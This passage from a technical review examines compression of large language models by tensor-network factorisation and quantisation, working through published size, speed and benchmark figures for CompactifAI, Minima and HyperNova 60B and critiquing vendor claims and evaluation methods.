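They then trained both the original and the factorised model on two summarisation datasets, XSum and Gigaword, and scored the summaries with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The factorised model kept about 90% of the original's score. Training both models provides a control that most studies of retrained models lack. But the test covers only the task both models had just been trained on, so it provides little evidence about what else the factorised model retained. The preprint also does not compare the method with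 plain quantisation at lower precision.

In the conference version of *CompactifAI*, Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2025) compressed LLaMA-2 7B from 7 billion parameters to 2.1 billion and briefly retrained it on general chat data. They then made a smaller version by using 4-bit storage for the layers they had left dense. The table compares these two models with the original and with plain 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation.

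| | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | Factorised | Factorised, dense layers at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 27.1 GB | 6.8 GB | 3.4 GB | 4.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.41 | 46.03 | 45.53 | 45.32 | 44.16 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 80.55 | 79.77 | 79.25 | 77.87 | 76.54 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 79.76 | 78.81 | 78.19 | 77.90 | 76.77 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 19.03 | 19.01 | 19.00 | 18.33 | 18.10 |
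| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.05 | 22.71 | 22.44 | 22.58 | 17.74 |

The headline figure for the smallest model is a 93% cut in memory. Going from 27.1 GB to 2.1 GB is a factor of 12.9, and it breaks down like this:

| Step | Size afterwards | Smaller by |
|---|---|---|
| Store at 16 bits instead of 32 | 13.6 GB | 2.0 |
| Factorise | 4.1 GB | 3.3 |
| Store the remaining dense layers at 4 bits | 2.1 GB | 1.95 |

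Lower precision contributes a factor of 3.9 and the tensor networks a factor of 3.3. The cut is 85% when measured from the 16-bit model that people actually run. Tomut and colleagues call the 4.1 GB model "88% compressed", but the sizes they report give 85%. Plain 4-bit quantisation gives 87.5%.

We can estimate how much of the model was factorised from the memory saved in the last step. Moving a weight from 16 bits to 4 saves 1.5 bytes, so a saving of 2.0 GB means that about 1.3 billion weights were still in dense layers, nearly two-thirds of the 2.1 billion parameters left after factorisation. The factorised matrices must therefore have shrunk from about 5.4 billion parameters to 0.7 billion, or roughly 7.5 times.

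The plain 4-bit model is smaller than the factorised model (3.4 GB against 4.1 GB) and scores higher on four of the five tests. The listed 3.4 GB is exactly an eighth of the original size, so it seems to leave out the scale factors. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights would bring it to 3.8 GB, still smaller than the factorised model. Most of the differences in score are under a point, and the factorised model's lead on GSM8K is about two questions. However, only the factorised model had extra training, so the comparison if anything favours factorisation. A figure caption also refers to MMLU data "used for healing", while the text lists only chat datasets. If the caption is right, the factorised models were trained on data from one of the five tests.

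The paper reports a loss of 2–3%. The 2.1 GB model loses an average of 3.1 points. It loses 4.0 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on GSM8K, where the score fell by 23% in relative terms.

That GSM8K result is also a rare measurement of how the two methods interact. Factorisation alone lowered the score by 0.47 points and 4-bit storage alone lowered it by 0.61, so the combined model would have lost about 1.1 points if the losses added up, but it lost 5.3. On the other four tests, the combined loss was within half a point of the sum. Tomut and colleagues chose which layers to factorise by measuring sensitivity, so the layers they left dense were probably the most sensitive, and those are the layers they then stored at 4 bits. They report no retraining after that step.

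Besides its weights, a running model keeps the key and value vectors of every earlier token in memory to avoid recomputing them. In LLaMA-2 7B at 16 bits, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 GB for a full context of 4,096 tokens. That is as much memory as the compressed model itself needs. Compression therefore reduces the total for weights and cache from 15.7 GB to 4.2 GB, a factor of 3.7, compared with 6.5 for the weights alone.

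### How much arithmetic a chain needs

Fewer parameters don't always mean less computation. An example is the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from the description of TT-SVD, which is split into three cores with bond dimension 100. To apply it to one token's vector, we first reshape the vector into a 16 × 16 × 16 tensor whose indices are the column digits j₁, j₂ and j₃. We then contract this tensor with one core at a time.

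1. **First core.** Sum over j₁. The result has 16 × 100 × 16 × 16 = 409,600 entries, each a sum of 16 products, which takes 6.6 million multiplications.
2. **Middle core.** Sum over the first bond and j₂. The result again has 409,600 entries, but each is now a sum of 1,600 products, which takes 655.4 million.
3. **Last core.** Sum over the second bond and j₃. This gives the 4,096 outputs, each a sum of 1,600 products, for another 6.6 million.

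The chain needs about 668 million multiplications per token in total. The dense matrix needs 16.8 million, one for each entry, so the chain needs about 40 times as many even though it stores 6.4 times fewer numbers.

The reason is that the chain uses each stored number in 256 multiplications per token, while a dense matrix uses each entry in one. The middle core, for example, acts as a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix that we apply to 256 different vectors, one for each combination of i₁ and j₃. An ordinary low-rank factorisation also uses each number only once per token, so at rank 318 it stores as many numbers as this chain but needs only 2.6 million multiplications.

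At bond dimension r, the chain needs 65,536 × (r² + 2r) multiplications, which is fewer than the dense matrix needs only up to r = 15. Even at r = 15, the chain is 257 times smaller than the matrix, which is far more compression than trained weights usually tolerate. Novikov and colleagues show that, in general, the number of multiplications for a chain of d cores grows at most in proportion to d · r² · m · max(M, N), where M × N is the size of the matrix and m is the largest row digit. They used very small bond dimensions, so their chains did save arithmetic.

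The order in which we multiply by the cores also affects time and memory. In the VGG-16 layer at bond dimension 4, starting from the first core takes 6.9 million multiplications and starting from the last takes 3.6 million, because the digits have different sizes. The dense layer needs 103 million. In the three-core example, starting from either end takes the same number of multiplications, but starting in the middle doubles that number and creates a temporary array of 41 million numbers, which is larger than the matrix we wanted to avoid storing.

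We can also multiply the cores together first to rebuild the dense matrix. This takes 2.33 billion multiplications, but we do it only once for all the tokens we process together.

| Method | One token | 1,000 tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | 16.8 million | 16.8 billion |
| Low-rank factorisation, rank 318 | 2.6 million | 2.6 billion |
| Cores in order | 668 million | 668 billion |
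| Middle core first | 1.3 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Rebuild the matrix, then multiply | 2.35 billion | 19.1 billion |

For four or more tokens, rebuilding a weight matrix takes less computation than applying the cores. Software can rebuild one matrix at a time, use it and discard it, which keeps most of the memory saving but means repeating the work. It can also rebuild every matrix when the model loads. The model then runs as fast as the original and needs as much memory, so this saves only disk space and download time.

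When a model generates text for one user, the processor spends most of its time reading weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre GPU, can read about 2 trillion bytes and do about 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds per second. At those rates, reading the dense matrix takes 17 microseconds. Reading the cores takes under 3 and the arithmetic about 4, so for a single token the chain could in theory be faster despite needing 40 times more arithmetic. With 100 tokens at once, the dense matrix still takes about 17 microseconds, because the GPU reads it once for all of them, while the chain's arithmetic takes 430. Real software falls well short of these rates, especially on small operations, each of which has its own start-up delay.

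### Measured speeds

Tarasov and colleagues call the difference between the size saved and the speed gained the "compression-realization gap":

ρ = C_B / S_T = (C_B / C_F) × (C_F / S_T)

The factorised model needs C_B times fewer bytes and C_F times fewer arithmetic operations than the dense model, and runs S_T times faster. A gap of 1 means all of the compression turned into speed. The first factor on the right depends only on the format and the order of multiplication, and is 256 in the three-core example. The second depends on how well the hardware handles the operations. For a fair comparison, both models must run on the same device at the same precision and with similar quality, and the dense model must use optimised software. Reading a prompt and generating an answer need separate timings, because the model reads many tokens at once but generates them one at a time.

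Few published measurements meet all of these conditions. Two recent ones cover Multiverse Computing products. In *Multiverse Computing CompactifAI*, Fovet, Chamoli and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed Llama 3.1 8B for the consultancy Sopra Steria. In *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs*, Alvarez, Genuardi and colleagues (2025) timed another compressed version of that model, with 3.2 billion parameters, for Multiverse itself. The table lists the second alongside the other tests that report both size and speed. A speed below 1 means the compressed model was slower.

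| Test | Parameters reduced by | Speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues, one layer, CPU, 1 image / 100 images | 50,972 | 13 / 1.03 |
| The same layer on a GPU | 50,972 | 1.4 / 2.6 |
| Tarasov and colleagues, GPT-2 small, batch of 1 | 1.2 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Tarasov and colleagues, GPT-2 small, batch of 32 | 1.2 | about 0.94–1.28 |
| Tomut and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B | 3.3 | 1.25 |
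| Kozyrev and Maiboroda, Qwen3-32B | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Alvarez and colleagues, laptop / Raspberry Pi | 2.5 | 2.1 / 2.6 |

In the oldest result, the speedup depended heavily on how many images were processed at once. On a CPU, the tensor-train layer was 13 times faster than the dense layer for a single image, because the dense layer had to read 392 MB of weights to process it. When 100 images shared that read, the advantage almost disappeared.

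Tarasov and colleagues timed one training step, a forward and a backward pass, for four factorised versions of GPT-2 small on an A100. Without a compiler that merges small operations, the factorised models took 2.5 to 5.2 times as long as the dense model at a batch size of 1. With the compiler, the only clear speedup was at a batch size of 32, where the chain with row and column digits on separate cores took 67.1 milliseconds against 86.0 for the dense model. This format also had the worst perplexity for its size.

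The 25% gain on LLaMA-2 7B is hard to attribute to factorisation, because Tomut and colleagues list the original model at 32 bits and the factorised one at 16, and this difference in precision could explain the whole gain. They also report that the factorised models trained twice as fast as the original on eight GPUs, which they explain by the smaller amount of data moved between GPUs and CPUs. Their 4-bit model ran 13% slower than the original, but they suspect the cause is inefficient software for quantised operations rather than 4-bit storage itself.

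Kozyrev and Maiboroda, whose Minima pipeline uses custom GPU code, acknowledge that simple implementations of tensor layers can be slower than dense ones. With 50 simultaneous requests, they report 44 tokens per second for each request instead of 34, so the gain persists under load. But some of their figures need explaining. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits has to read 64 GB of weights for every token, so the reported baseline of 40 tokens per second would require 2.6 TB per second, more than the single A100 they name can deliver. More oddly, they give Qwen3-32B scores of 80.5 on HellaSwag and 23.0 on GSM8K, almost exactly what Tomut and colleagues report for the much weaker LLaMA-2 7B. A 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 should solve far more than 23% of GSM8K problems. Until these discrepancies are explained, Minima is weak evidence that tensor networks preserve quality at this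 scale.

In the Sopra Steria test, the compressed model answered 104 questions in 18.2% less time than the original when answers could run to 1,000 tokens, but it also wrote 18.1% fewer tokens, so the time per token was almost unchanged. With answers capped at 200 tokens, the time saving was 5.7%. Energy use per token fell by 25.6%. Fovet and colleagues used plain PyTorch instead of faster serving software. They didn't test quantisation alongside the compression, although they mention savings of 20–30% from quantisation in their earlier work, with larger losses of accuracy.

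In the last row of the table, the speed-up comes closest to matching the reduction in size because the model contains no tensor networks. Alvarez and colleagues used tensor networks only to choose which parts to prune, as was done for Quasar 1.1. The resulting model is an ordinary transformer with smaller dense matrices, which any software runs efficiently. A speed-up close to the reduction in size is therefore a hint that a product was pruned rather than factorised.

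### Comparisons at the same size

Zagitov and colleagues made the broadest comparison at equal storage. The table shows their results for GPT-J at storage savings of about 17–18%, without repair. Plain truncated SVD, applied without any sample text, represents the matrix methods.

| Method | Storage saved | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 11.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | up to about 18% | no visible change |
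| Tucker for attention, truncated SVD for feed-forward | about 17% | about 19 |
| Tucker for attention, tensor train for feed-forward | 17.2% | 28.3 |
| Tensor train for both | 17.2% | 30.2 |

Replacing the feed-forward tensor trains with low-rank matrices removed more than half of the damage. But the two versions were matched on total saving, not on how much each matrix was compressed. At rank 1,024, truncated SVD made each feed-forward matrix 3.2 times smaller, while the tensor trains made each one several hundred times smaller. Judging by GPT-J's layer sizes, the low-rank version had to compress six layers to save 17%, and the tensor-train version five. The difference in damage may therefore be due as much to extreme compression of a few layers as to the format. Using tensor trains with larger bonds in the same six layers would be a better test. When Beatini and colleagues compressed a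 single Llama matrix fourfold in both formats, the SVD still did better, but by only a few hundredths of a point of perplexity.

Tensor methods sometimes outperform matrix methods. In the VGG-16 experiment, a low-rank layer that made the network 3.7 times smaller raised the error rate to 14.9%, while a tensor train that made the network 3.9 times smaller left the rate at 11.2%. Both layers learned their weights in the compressed format, so the Tucker method of Chen and colleagues is more relevant to finished models. It beat separate activation-weighted SVDs, but only on attention weights.

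Zagitov and colleagues compared the Tucker method TD-MoE with the matrix method MoBE in mixture-of-experts models. MoBE writes an expert's gate or up projection as a product AB. Each expert has its own A, while its B is a weighted sum of a few basis matrices that all experts in the layer share. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with up to half of the 48 layers compressed, MoBE stayed close to the original model's perplexity at every compression ratio tested, while TD-MoE did much worse. MoBE also altered GPT-OSS-20B less than TD-MoE did at the same storage.

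Calling MoBE a "matrix method" is a little misleading, because a weighted sum of shared matrices is also a factorisation along the expert index, much like one factor of a Tucker decomposition. MoBE differs mainly in leaving each expert a private matrix, whereas TD-MoE makes all experts share the same input and output directions. The experiment is therefore better evidence against sharing these directions than against tensor structure in general.

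Quantisation beat every other method. Zagitov and colleagues used the crudest version, which rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels for 4 bits or 256 levels for 8 bits, without sample text or training. Perplexity stayed level with the original model's across the range they tested. Only HASSLE-free, the sparse-plus-low-rank method, came close, and only at small savings. The range understates quantisation's advantage, because they rounded only the layers that the other methods had compressed. Rounding seven of GPT-J's 28 layers from 16 bits to 4 saves about 18%. Rounding all of them would save 75%, which none of the tensor formats approached.

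The repair stage in these experiments was very light, so full retraining might recover more of the lost quality. Zagitov and colleagues tested only two dense models, from 2021 and 2023, and two mixture-of-experts models. Newer training methods such as the Muon optimiser produce weights with different singular values, which may compress differently. They also rebuilt every compressed layer as a dense matrix before testing, so the experiments measured quality but not speed. Longer retraining doesn't obviously reverse the ranking. CompactifAI's factorised model had much more retraining than these models, and the plain 4-bit version was still smaller and scored better on four of five tests.

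### Combining factorisation with quantisation

Proponents reply that factorisation can be combined with other compression methods. Tomut and colleagues describe their method as compatible with quantisation, pruning and distillation, and Kozyrev and Maiboroda point out that the cores of a factorised model can be stored at low precision. Zagitov and colleagues partly agree, concluding that factorisation without retraining is at best a complement to quantisation.

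The reply's arithmetic is correct, since a model with a third as many numbers, each stored in a quarter of the bits, is 12 times smaller. It is unclear whether the errors combine as conveniently, and the GSM8K result suggests they may not. Tarasov and colleagues note that factorising a matrix changes the spread of values and the sensitivity of each part, so a precision that suits the matrix may not suit its cores. They recommend choosing ranks and precisions together rather than one after the other. DecoQuant, their example of giving different cores different precisions, is applied to the cache of keys and values, so it doesn't test the idea on weights. CompactifAI's smallest model doesn't test it either, because its cores stayed at 16 bits.

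Speedups combine even less simply than size reductions. If a method speeds up only a fraction p of the running time, by a factor s, the whole model runs at most 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster, the same formula as for size. For example, doubling the speed of matrix operations that take 60% of the running time makes the model about 1.4 times faster. Once quantisation has reduced the time spent reading weights, factorisation can save less time there, and the extra arithmetic for the cores takes up a larger share of the running time.

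Tarasov and colleagues propose testing four systems: the original model, the factorised model, the quantised model, and the combination. Tomut and colleagues include all four, but they don't compare their combined model with anything of the same size. It takes up 2.1 GB, or about 2.5 bits for each weight of the original LLaMA-2 7B. The missing comparisons are with LLaMA-2 7B quantised to 2.5 bits and retrained in the same way, and with a smaller dense model of about 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits. If the combination doesn't outperform both, the tensor networks add nothing that lower precision or a smaller model wouldn't provide.

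## What benchmark scores show about a compressed model

Two models with equal benchmark scores can still differ on many questions, with one model right and the other wrong. These differences are called flips.

### Flips

Suppose the original and the factorised model each answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. If they miss the same 250 questions, there are no flips. If they miss entirely different questions, there are 500 flips, 250 from right to wrong and 250 from wrong to right. The score is still unchanged, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the score even though they all count towards the number of flips.

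*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) found that models compressed by quantisation and similar methods often kept their accuracy even though many answers flipped, with similar numbers going from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Models with many flips also did worse than their originals in open-ended conversation. The paper proposed reporting flips together with a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. Its evidence does not come from tensor networks, but flips in opposite directions offset each other in the accuracy score under any compression method.

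### Divergence between output distributions

The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives option v the probability p_v and the compressed model gives it q_v, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ_v p_v ln(p_v / q_v)

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The hypothetical models A, B and C from the first section all scored 3 of 4. On question 1, the original gave the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and B gave it 0.55, so the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.55) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.45), or about 0.41.

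| Model | Flips | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| B | 0 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B diverge from the original by almost the same amount, but only A has flips, so an evaluator needs both measures. Divergence also counts improvements. On question 3, B gave the correct answer a higher probability than the original did, which added 0.28 to B's divergence.

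To compare a compressed language model with the original, an evaluator runs both on the same text and averages the divergence across all tokens. Some publishers of compressed models now do this routinely. *GLM-5.2 Hybrid v3*, a community-made quantised version of GLM-5.2, has a reported mean divergence of 0.0803 from the 16-bit model and a median of 0.00083. The mean is about 100 times the median, so a small share of tokens accounts for most of the change. The two models rank the same next token first 93.9% of the time. When the quantised model writes its own text, its reasoning is 56% longer than the original's. This is hard to guess from the other figures because they come from fixed text, where neither model has to continue from its own earlier deviations.

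A vendor can also train a model to reduce the divergence. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) describes how Multiverse Computing does this when it retrains compressed models. To save memory, the company stores only the original model's 100 most likely tokens at each position. The loss is smallest when the compressed model gives all of its probability to those 100 tokens, so training pushes the probability of every other token towards zero. An evaluator should therefore measure the divergence over the whole vocabulary, on text that the vendor didn't train on.

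### Chance and noise

Multiple-choice scores include some correct guesses. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25% on average. A model that falls from 74.64% to 65.56% keeps 88% of its score but only 82% of its lead over guessing. Two models that guess at random on 1,000 such questions would each get about 250 right, but about 375 answers would flip between correct and incorrect from one model to the other.

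The choice of questions also adds noise. A model that gets 75% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. If both models answer the same questions, counting flips (questions that only one of the models gets right) gives a more sensitive test. When compression has no real effect on accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so the net change has a standard deviation of about √F questions for F flips. A net loss of 20 questions is two standard deviations if there were 100 flips, but less than one if there were 500.

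Most reasoning models also pick their words partly at random, so an evaluator should also compare two runs of the original model. Suppose the original always gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right, always gets 100 wrong and has an even chance on the other 300. Every run then scores about 750, but any two runs differ on about 150 questions. A compressed model that differs from the original on 150 questions would therefore differ no more than a second run of the original. KL divergence on a fixed text avoids this problem because it compares the models' probabilities instead of answers drawn from them.

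### HyperNova 60B: size and method

HyperNova 60B is Multiverse Computing's compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weights mixture-of-experts model. The first version (Multiverse Computing, *HyperNova-60B*, 2026) came out in January. It has 59 billion parameters and uses 4.8 billion per token, compared with 117 billion and 5.1 billion for the original. Retrained versions of about the same size followed in February (2602) and May (2605).

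Multiverse Computing has given three different sizes for the original model. *Multiverse debuts HyperNova 60B compressed AI model* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported the company's figure of 61 GB in February. The company's own article, *HyperNova 60B 2602* (2026), gives 65 GB, and its May model card, *HyperNova 60B 2605*, gives 121.54 GB.

The first two figures are consistent with the same file size in different units. According to *gpt-oss-120b-reap-48*, a pruned version by another developer, the original file is 65.2 GB (65.2 billion bytes), or 60.7 gibibytes of 2³⁰ bytes each. The parameter count gives the same size. The original has 36 layers of 128 experts, and each expert has three 2,880 × 2,880 matrices. The experts therefore hold 114.7 billion weights, which take up 60.9 GB at 4.25 bits each, including scale factors. The other 2.1 billion weights take up 4.3 GB at 16 bits each.

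The figure of 121.54 is almost twice 60.7, which suggests that someone counted the weights twice. It can't be the size at 16 bits, which would be about 234 GB. A later version of the card, on the hosting company FriendliAI's site, lists 65 GB instead, but neither version gives a reason. The compressed model's 32 GB is probably in gibibytes too, because 58.7 billion parameters stored the same way would take about 34 billion bytes. The real reduction is then about 1.9 times, not the 3.8 times implied by the first May card.

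It is less clear what the company removed. In its article, the company says it used "quantum-inspired tensor decomposition" to find redundancy in the model's routing structure. The February model card, Multiverse Computing's *HyperNova 60B 2602*, says only that the technology is proprietary. Neither document describes tensor-train layers, gives bond dimensions or states how many experts remain.

The parameter counts suggest how HyperNova was compressed. In the original model, each token uses 5.1 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion belong to the 4 experts it uses out of 128 in each layer. If the company had factorised every expert matrix separately to half its size, each token would use only about 3.3 billion. If it had only removed experts, the number would have stayed at 5.1 billion, as it did in *gpt-oss-120b-reap-48*, which keeps 48 experts per layer. HyperNova uses 4.8 billion, which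 is much closer to 5.1 billion. This fits a model with fewer experts and a few smaller matrices, but factors shared between experts could produce similar counts. HyperNova's scores are therefore evidence about a commercial product, but only weak evidence about factorised matrices.

### HyperNova 60B: the scores

Multiverse Computing compares the original model with the February and May versions at high reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model write more before it answers. The later model card also lists safety tests, which the next section covers.

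| Benchmark | Original | February (2602) | May (2605) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench Telecom (customer support with tools) | 63.74 | 60.53 | 61.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.50 | 7.28 | 14.97 |
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 24.24 | 12.12 | 15.91 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 62.75 | 51.53 | 68.68 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 41.52 | 33.53 | 36.00 |
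| Aider (code editing) | 43.60 | 26.2 | 34.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.64 | 65.56 | 71.92 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 93.67 | 86.00 | 90.00 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 79.64 | 74.25 | 76.77 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 67.01 | 59.40 | 66.57 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 49.00 | 35.67 | 40.33 |

The February version scored 3.2 points below the original on Tau2-bench, but less than half as much on Humanity's Last Exam and exactly half as much on Terminal Bench. The Tau2-bench difference is within the noise. The percentages match 218 successes for the original and 207 for the February version out of 342 attempts, which fits 114 tasks run three times. The 11-point loss on Humanity's Last Exam is far too large to be noise, even from a single run, because that benchmark has more than 2,000 questions.

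Terminal Bench is in between. Its percentages match 32 successes in 132 attempts (44 tasks run three times) for the original, 16 for the February version and 21 for the May version. The February card listed the February version at 16%, or 21 successes, with the same settings apart from the version of the serving software. That model's two scores therefore differ by five successes, as much as the whole improvement the company reports from February to May. Opper's *HyperNova 60B 2605*, a listing of scores it describes as independent, has the May version at 24%, level with the company's figure for the original.

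The choice of settings mattered as well. For most of the February card, the company used medium reasoning effort, and some of the gaps were much smaller:

| Benchmark | February card: original / 2602 | May card: original / 2602 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 69 / 69 | 74.64 / 65.56 |
| IFBench | 63 / 60 | 67.01 / 59.40 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66 / 64 | 62.75 / 51.53 |
| AIME25 | 80 / 76 | 93.67 / 86.00 |

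On GPQA Diamond, the two models were level at medium effort. At high effort, which allows longer reasoning, the original's score rose and the compressed model's fell, leaving them nine points apart. The company also changed its testing software for some benchmarks, so effort may not explain the whole difference. Still, a buyer who planned to use high effort would have learned little from the February card.

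That card also compares HyperNova with GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller model in the same family, which has about a third as many parameters as HyperNova. The company dropped this comparison in May. The two models tied on MMLU-Pro (74) and LiveCodeBench (64), and GPT-OSS-20B was slightly ahead on SciCode, long documents and a test of factual knowledge. HyperNova was ahead by four to seven points on AIME25, GPQA Diamond, IFBench and Terminal Bench. For some uses, then, the smaller model would have been nearly as good without any compression.

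### Losses from compression and losses from retraining

According to Multiverse Computing, the January version of the compressed model matched the original on reasoning but could not use tools reliably. It scored 25 on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and 12 on Tau2-bench. The original scored 64 and 68 on these tests, according to the February model card. The company then trained the compressed model on examples written by a larger model, which raised its scores to 62 and 61. According to the company's article, this training also made the model better at everything else.

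An outside test of the January version casts doubt on that last claim. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia paper, compares that version with the original and also presents Nvidia's own compressed model. The next table shows how many points each version lost relative to the original in Nvidia's tests at high effort.

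| Benchmark | January (Bercovich and colleagues) | February (Multiverse Computing) | May (Multiverse Computing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.5 | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.9 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| AIME25 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| SciCode | 3.4 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.4 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| IFBench | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

On the first four tests, the February version was further from the original than the January version. The halved score on Humanity's Last Exam therefore probably came from the retraining for tool use, not the earlier compression. The two laboratories used different sampling settings, so the smaller differences in the table may not be real. But the original's score on Humanity's Last Exam was almost the same at both laboratories, 18.16 and 18.50, while HyperNova's fell from 16.64 to 7.28. In May, further distillation recovered most of that loss.

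The January results also contradict the company's claim that the model equals its parent on every major reasoning benchmark. At medium effort, Bercovich and colleagues measured 78.86 on MMLU-Pro for the original and 71.03 for the compressed model. The company also reported 71 for the compressed model, so its score is consistent with theirs, but its claim of equality is wrong.

### Scores above the original

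In May, the compressed model scored 68.68 on LiveCodeBench, six points above the original. The February version was about the same size but scored 51.53, so the 17-point rise must have come mainly from added training by distillation rather than from removing parameters. The original had no such training and might well score higher than 68.68 with it.

The May version of HyperNova scores below the original on three of the four coding tests, by 5.5 points on SciCode, 8.3 on Terminal Bench and 9.4 on Aider. Only the LiveCodeBench result supports the article's conclusion that HyperNova now writes code better than the original. All four scores rose between February and May, LiveCodeBench by 17 points and the others by 2 to 8. One possible reason for the larger gain is that the training data resembled LiveCodeBench's problems more than the other tests' tasks.

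LiveCodeBench is meant to prevent memorisation by using problems newer than a model's training data. According to FriendliAI's copy of the card, the company used problems from July to December 2024. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the original's knowledge cutoff, so those problems were new to it. But they were more than a year old when the company retrained HyperNova. There is no evidence that they were in the retraining data, but problems published after May 2026 would allow a fairer comparison of the two models.

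Bercovich and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from GPT-OSS-120B and limited some attention layers to recent tokens. After retraining with distillation and reinforcement learning, the resulting 88-billion-parameter model averaged 59.44 on eight benchmarks, against 59.20 for the original. The lead comes entirely from RULER, a long-context test on which the compressed model scored 59.80 and the original 50.89. On the other seven benchmarks, the compressed model averaged one point lower than the original. Bercovich and colleagues had also adjusted how the compressed model encodes token positions, and they acknowledge that the same adjustment might help the original.

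### Accuracy for a given cost

A compressed reasoning model can also lose part of its speed advantage by producing longer answers. On eight H100 GPUs with very long inputs and outputs, Bercovich and colleagues found that the January HyperNova produced 73% more tokens per second than the original. But its answers at high effort were 35% longer, so it completed only 29% more requests per second. The table gives requests per second relative to the original at high effort on the same hardware.

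| Model and reasoning effort | Average accuracy | Tokens per answer | Requests, eight GPUs | Requests, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, high | 59.2% | 12,700 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HyperNova, high | 51.9% | 17,090 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Original, medium | 53.7% | 2,970 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| HyperNova, medium | 46.2% | 3,650 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| Original, low | 45.4% | 1,340 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| HyperNova, low | 38.8% | 1,590 | 13.9 | 31.6 |

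The original model at medium effort is more accurate than the compressed model, HyperNova, at high effort, and it completes more requests on either hardware setup. Lowering the original's effort is therefore worth trying before switching to HyperNova for high-effort work. HyperNova does better when memory is scarce. On one GPU, HyperNova at medium effort is slightly more accurate than the original at low effort and completes 45% more requests.

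Nvidia has an interest in this comparison because HyperNova competes with its own model. Later versions of HyperNova may do better, but there is little independent evidence about them. Artificial Analysis' *HyperNova 60B 2605* confirms the parameter counts. Multiverse Computing presents the May version's score of 29.3 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index as validation of "comparable intelligence", but the same article lists GPT-OSS-120B among the larger models that clearly outscore it.

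### Scoring by similarity to another model

Some tests of compressed models have no answer key. In Sopra Steria's test of Llama 3.1 8B compressed with CompactifAI, Fovet and colleagues had GPT-4o write reference answers to 104 questions, then scored the original and compressed models from 0 to 1 on how closely their answers matched GPT-4o's.

| Measure | Original, 200 tokens | Compressed, 200 tokens | Original, 1,000 tokens | Compressed, 1,000 tokens |
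|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.247 | 0.255 | 0.184 | 0.202 |
| Similar meaning | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.751 | 0.763 |
| Factual correctness | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.587 | 0.585 |
| Answer correctness | 0.553 | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.588 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.722 | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.705 |

The results are consistent with Fovet and colleagues' conclusion that the compressed model maintained its accuracy, but also with a modest loss. They measured factual correctness only on questions that came with a context, so those scores come from fewer than 104 answers, and even the largest difference on that measure, 0.034, could be noise. The 200-token limit cut off most answers. The compressed model also wrote 18% less when allowed 1,000 tokens, and shorter answers can score higher on word overlap without being better.

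None of these measures compares the compressed model with its original. The two models could match GPT-4o equally well while giving different answers to the same question. The test would have been more informative if Fovet and colleagues had also scored the compressed model's answer to each question against the original's, and two of the original's answers to that question against each other.

Alvarez and colleagues used the same kind of scoring with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference. On a laptop, the compressed vision model Axolotl averaged 77.4% similarity, against 70.5% for the uncompressed Qwen2. Gilda, a compressed model for summarising text, beat its baseline by 9.1% on the laptop and 13.8% on a Raspberry Pi. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that compression improves the model by removing noisy parameters. But the device shouldn't much affect the quality of a model's summaries,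 so the gap between 9.1% and 13.8% suggests that several points are measurement noise. A perfect copy would have scored the same as the original on both devices, so if the gains are real, the compressed models' answers have changed, and we can't tell from similarity to Gemini which of the original's behaviours changed.

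## Testing calibration, refusals and other behaviour

A bank may send only a model's low-confidence answers to a clerk for checking, and a school may rely on a chatbot to refuse certain requests. Benchmark scores don't show whether a compressed model will still give low confidence to answers that are likely to be wrong, or still refuse those requests.

### Confidence and correctness

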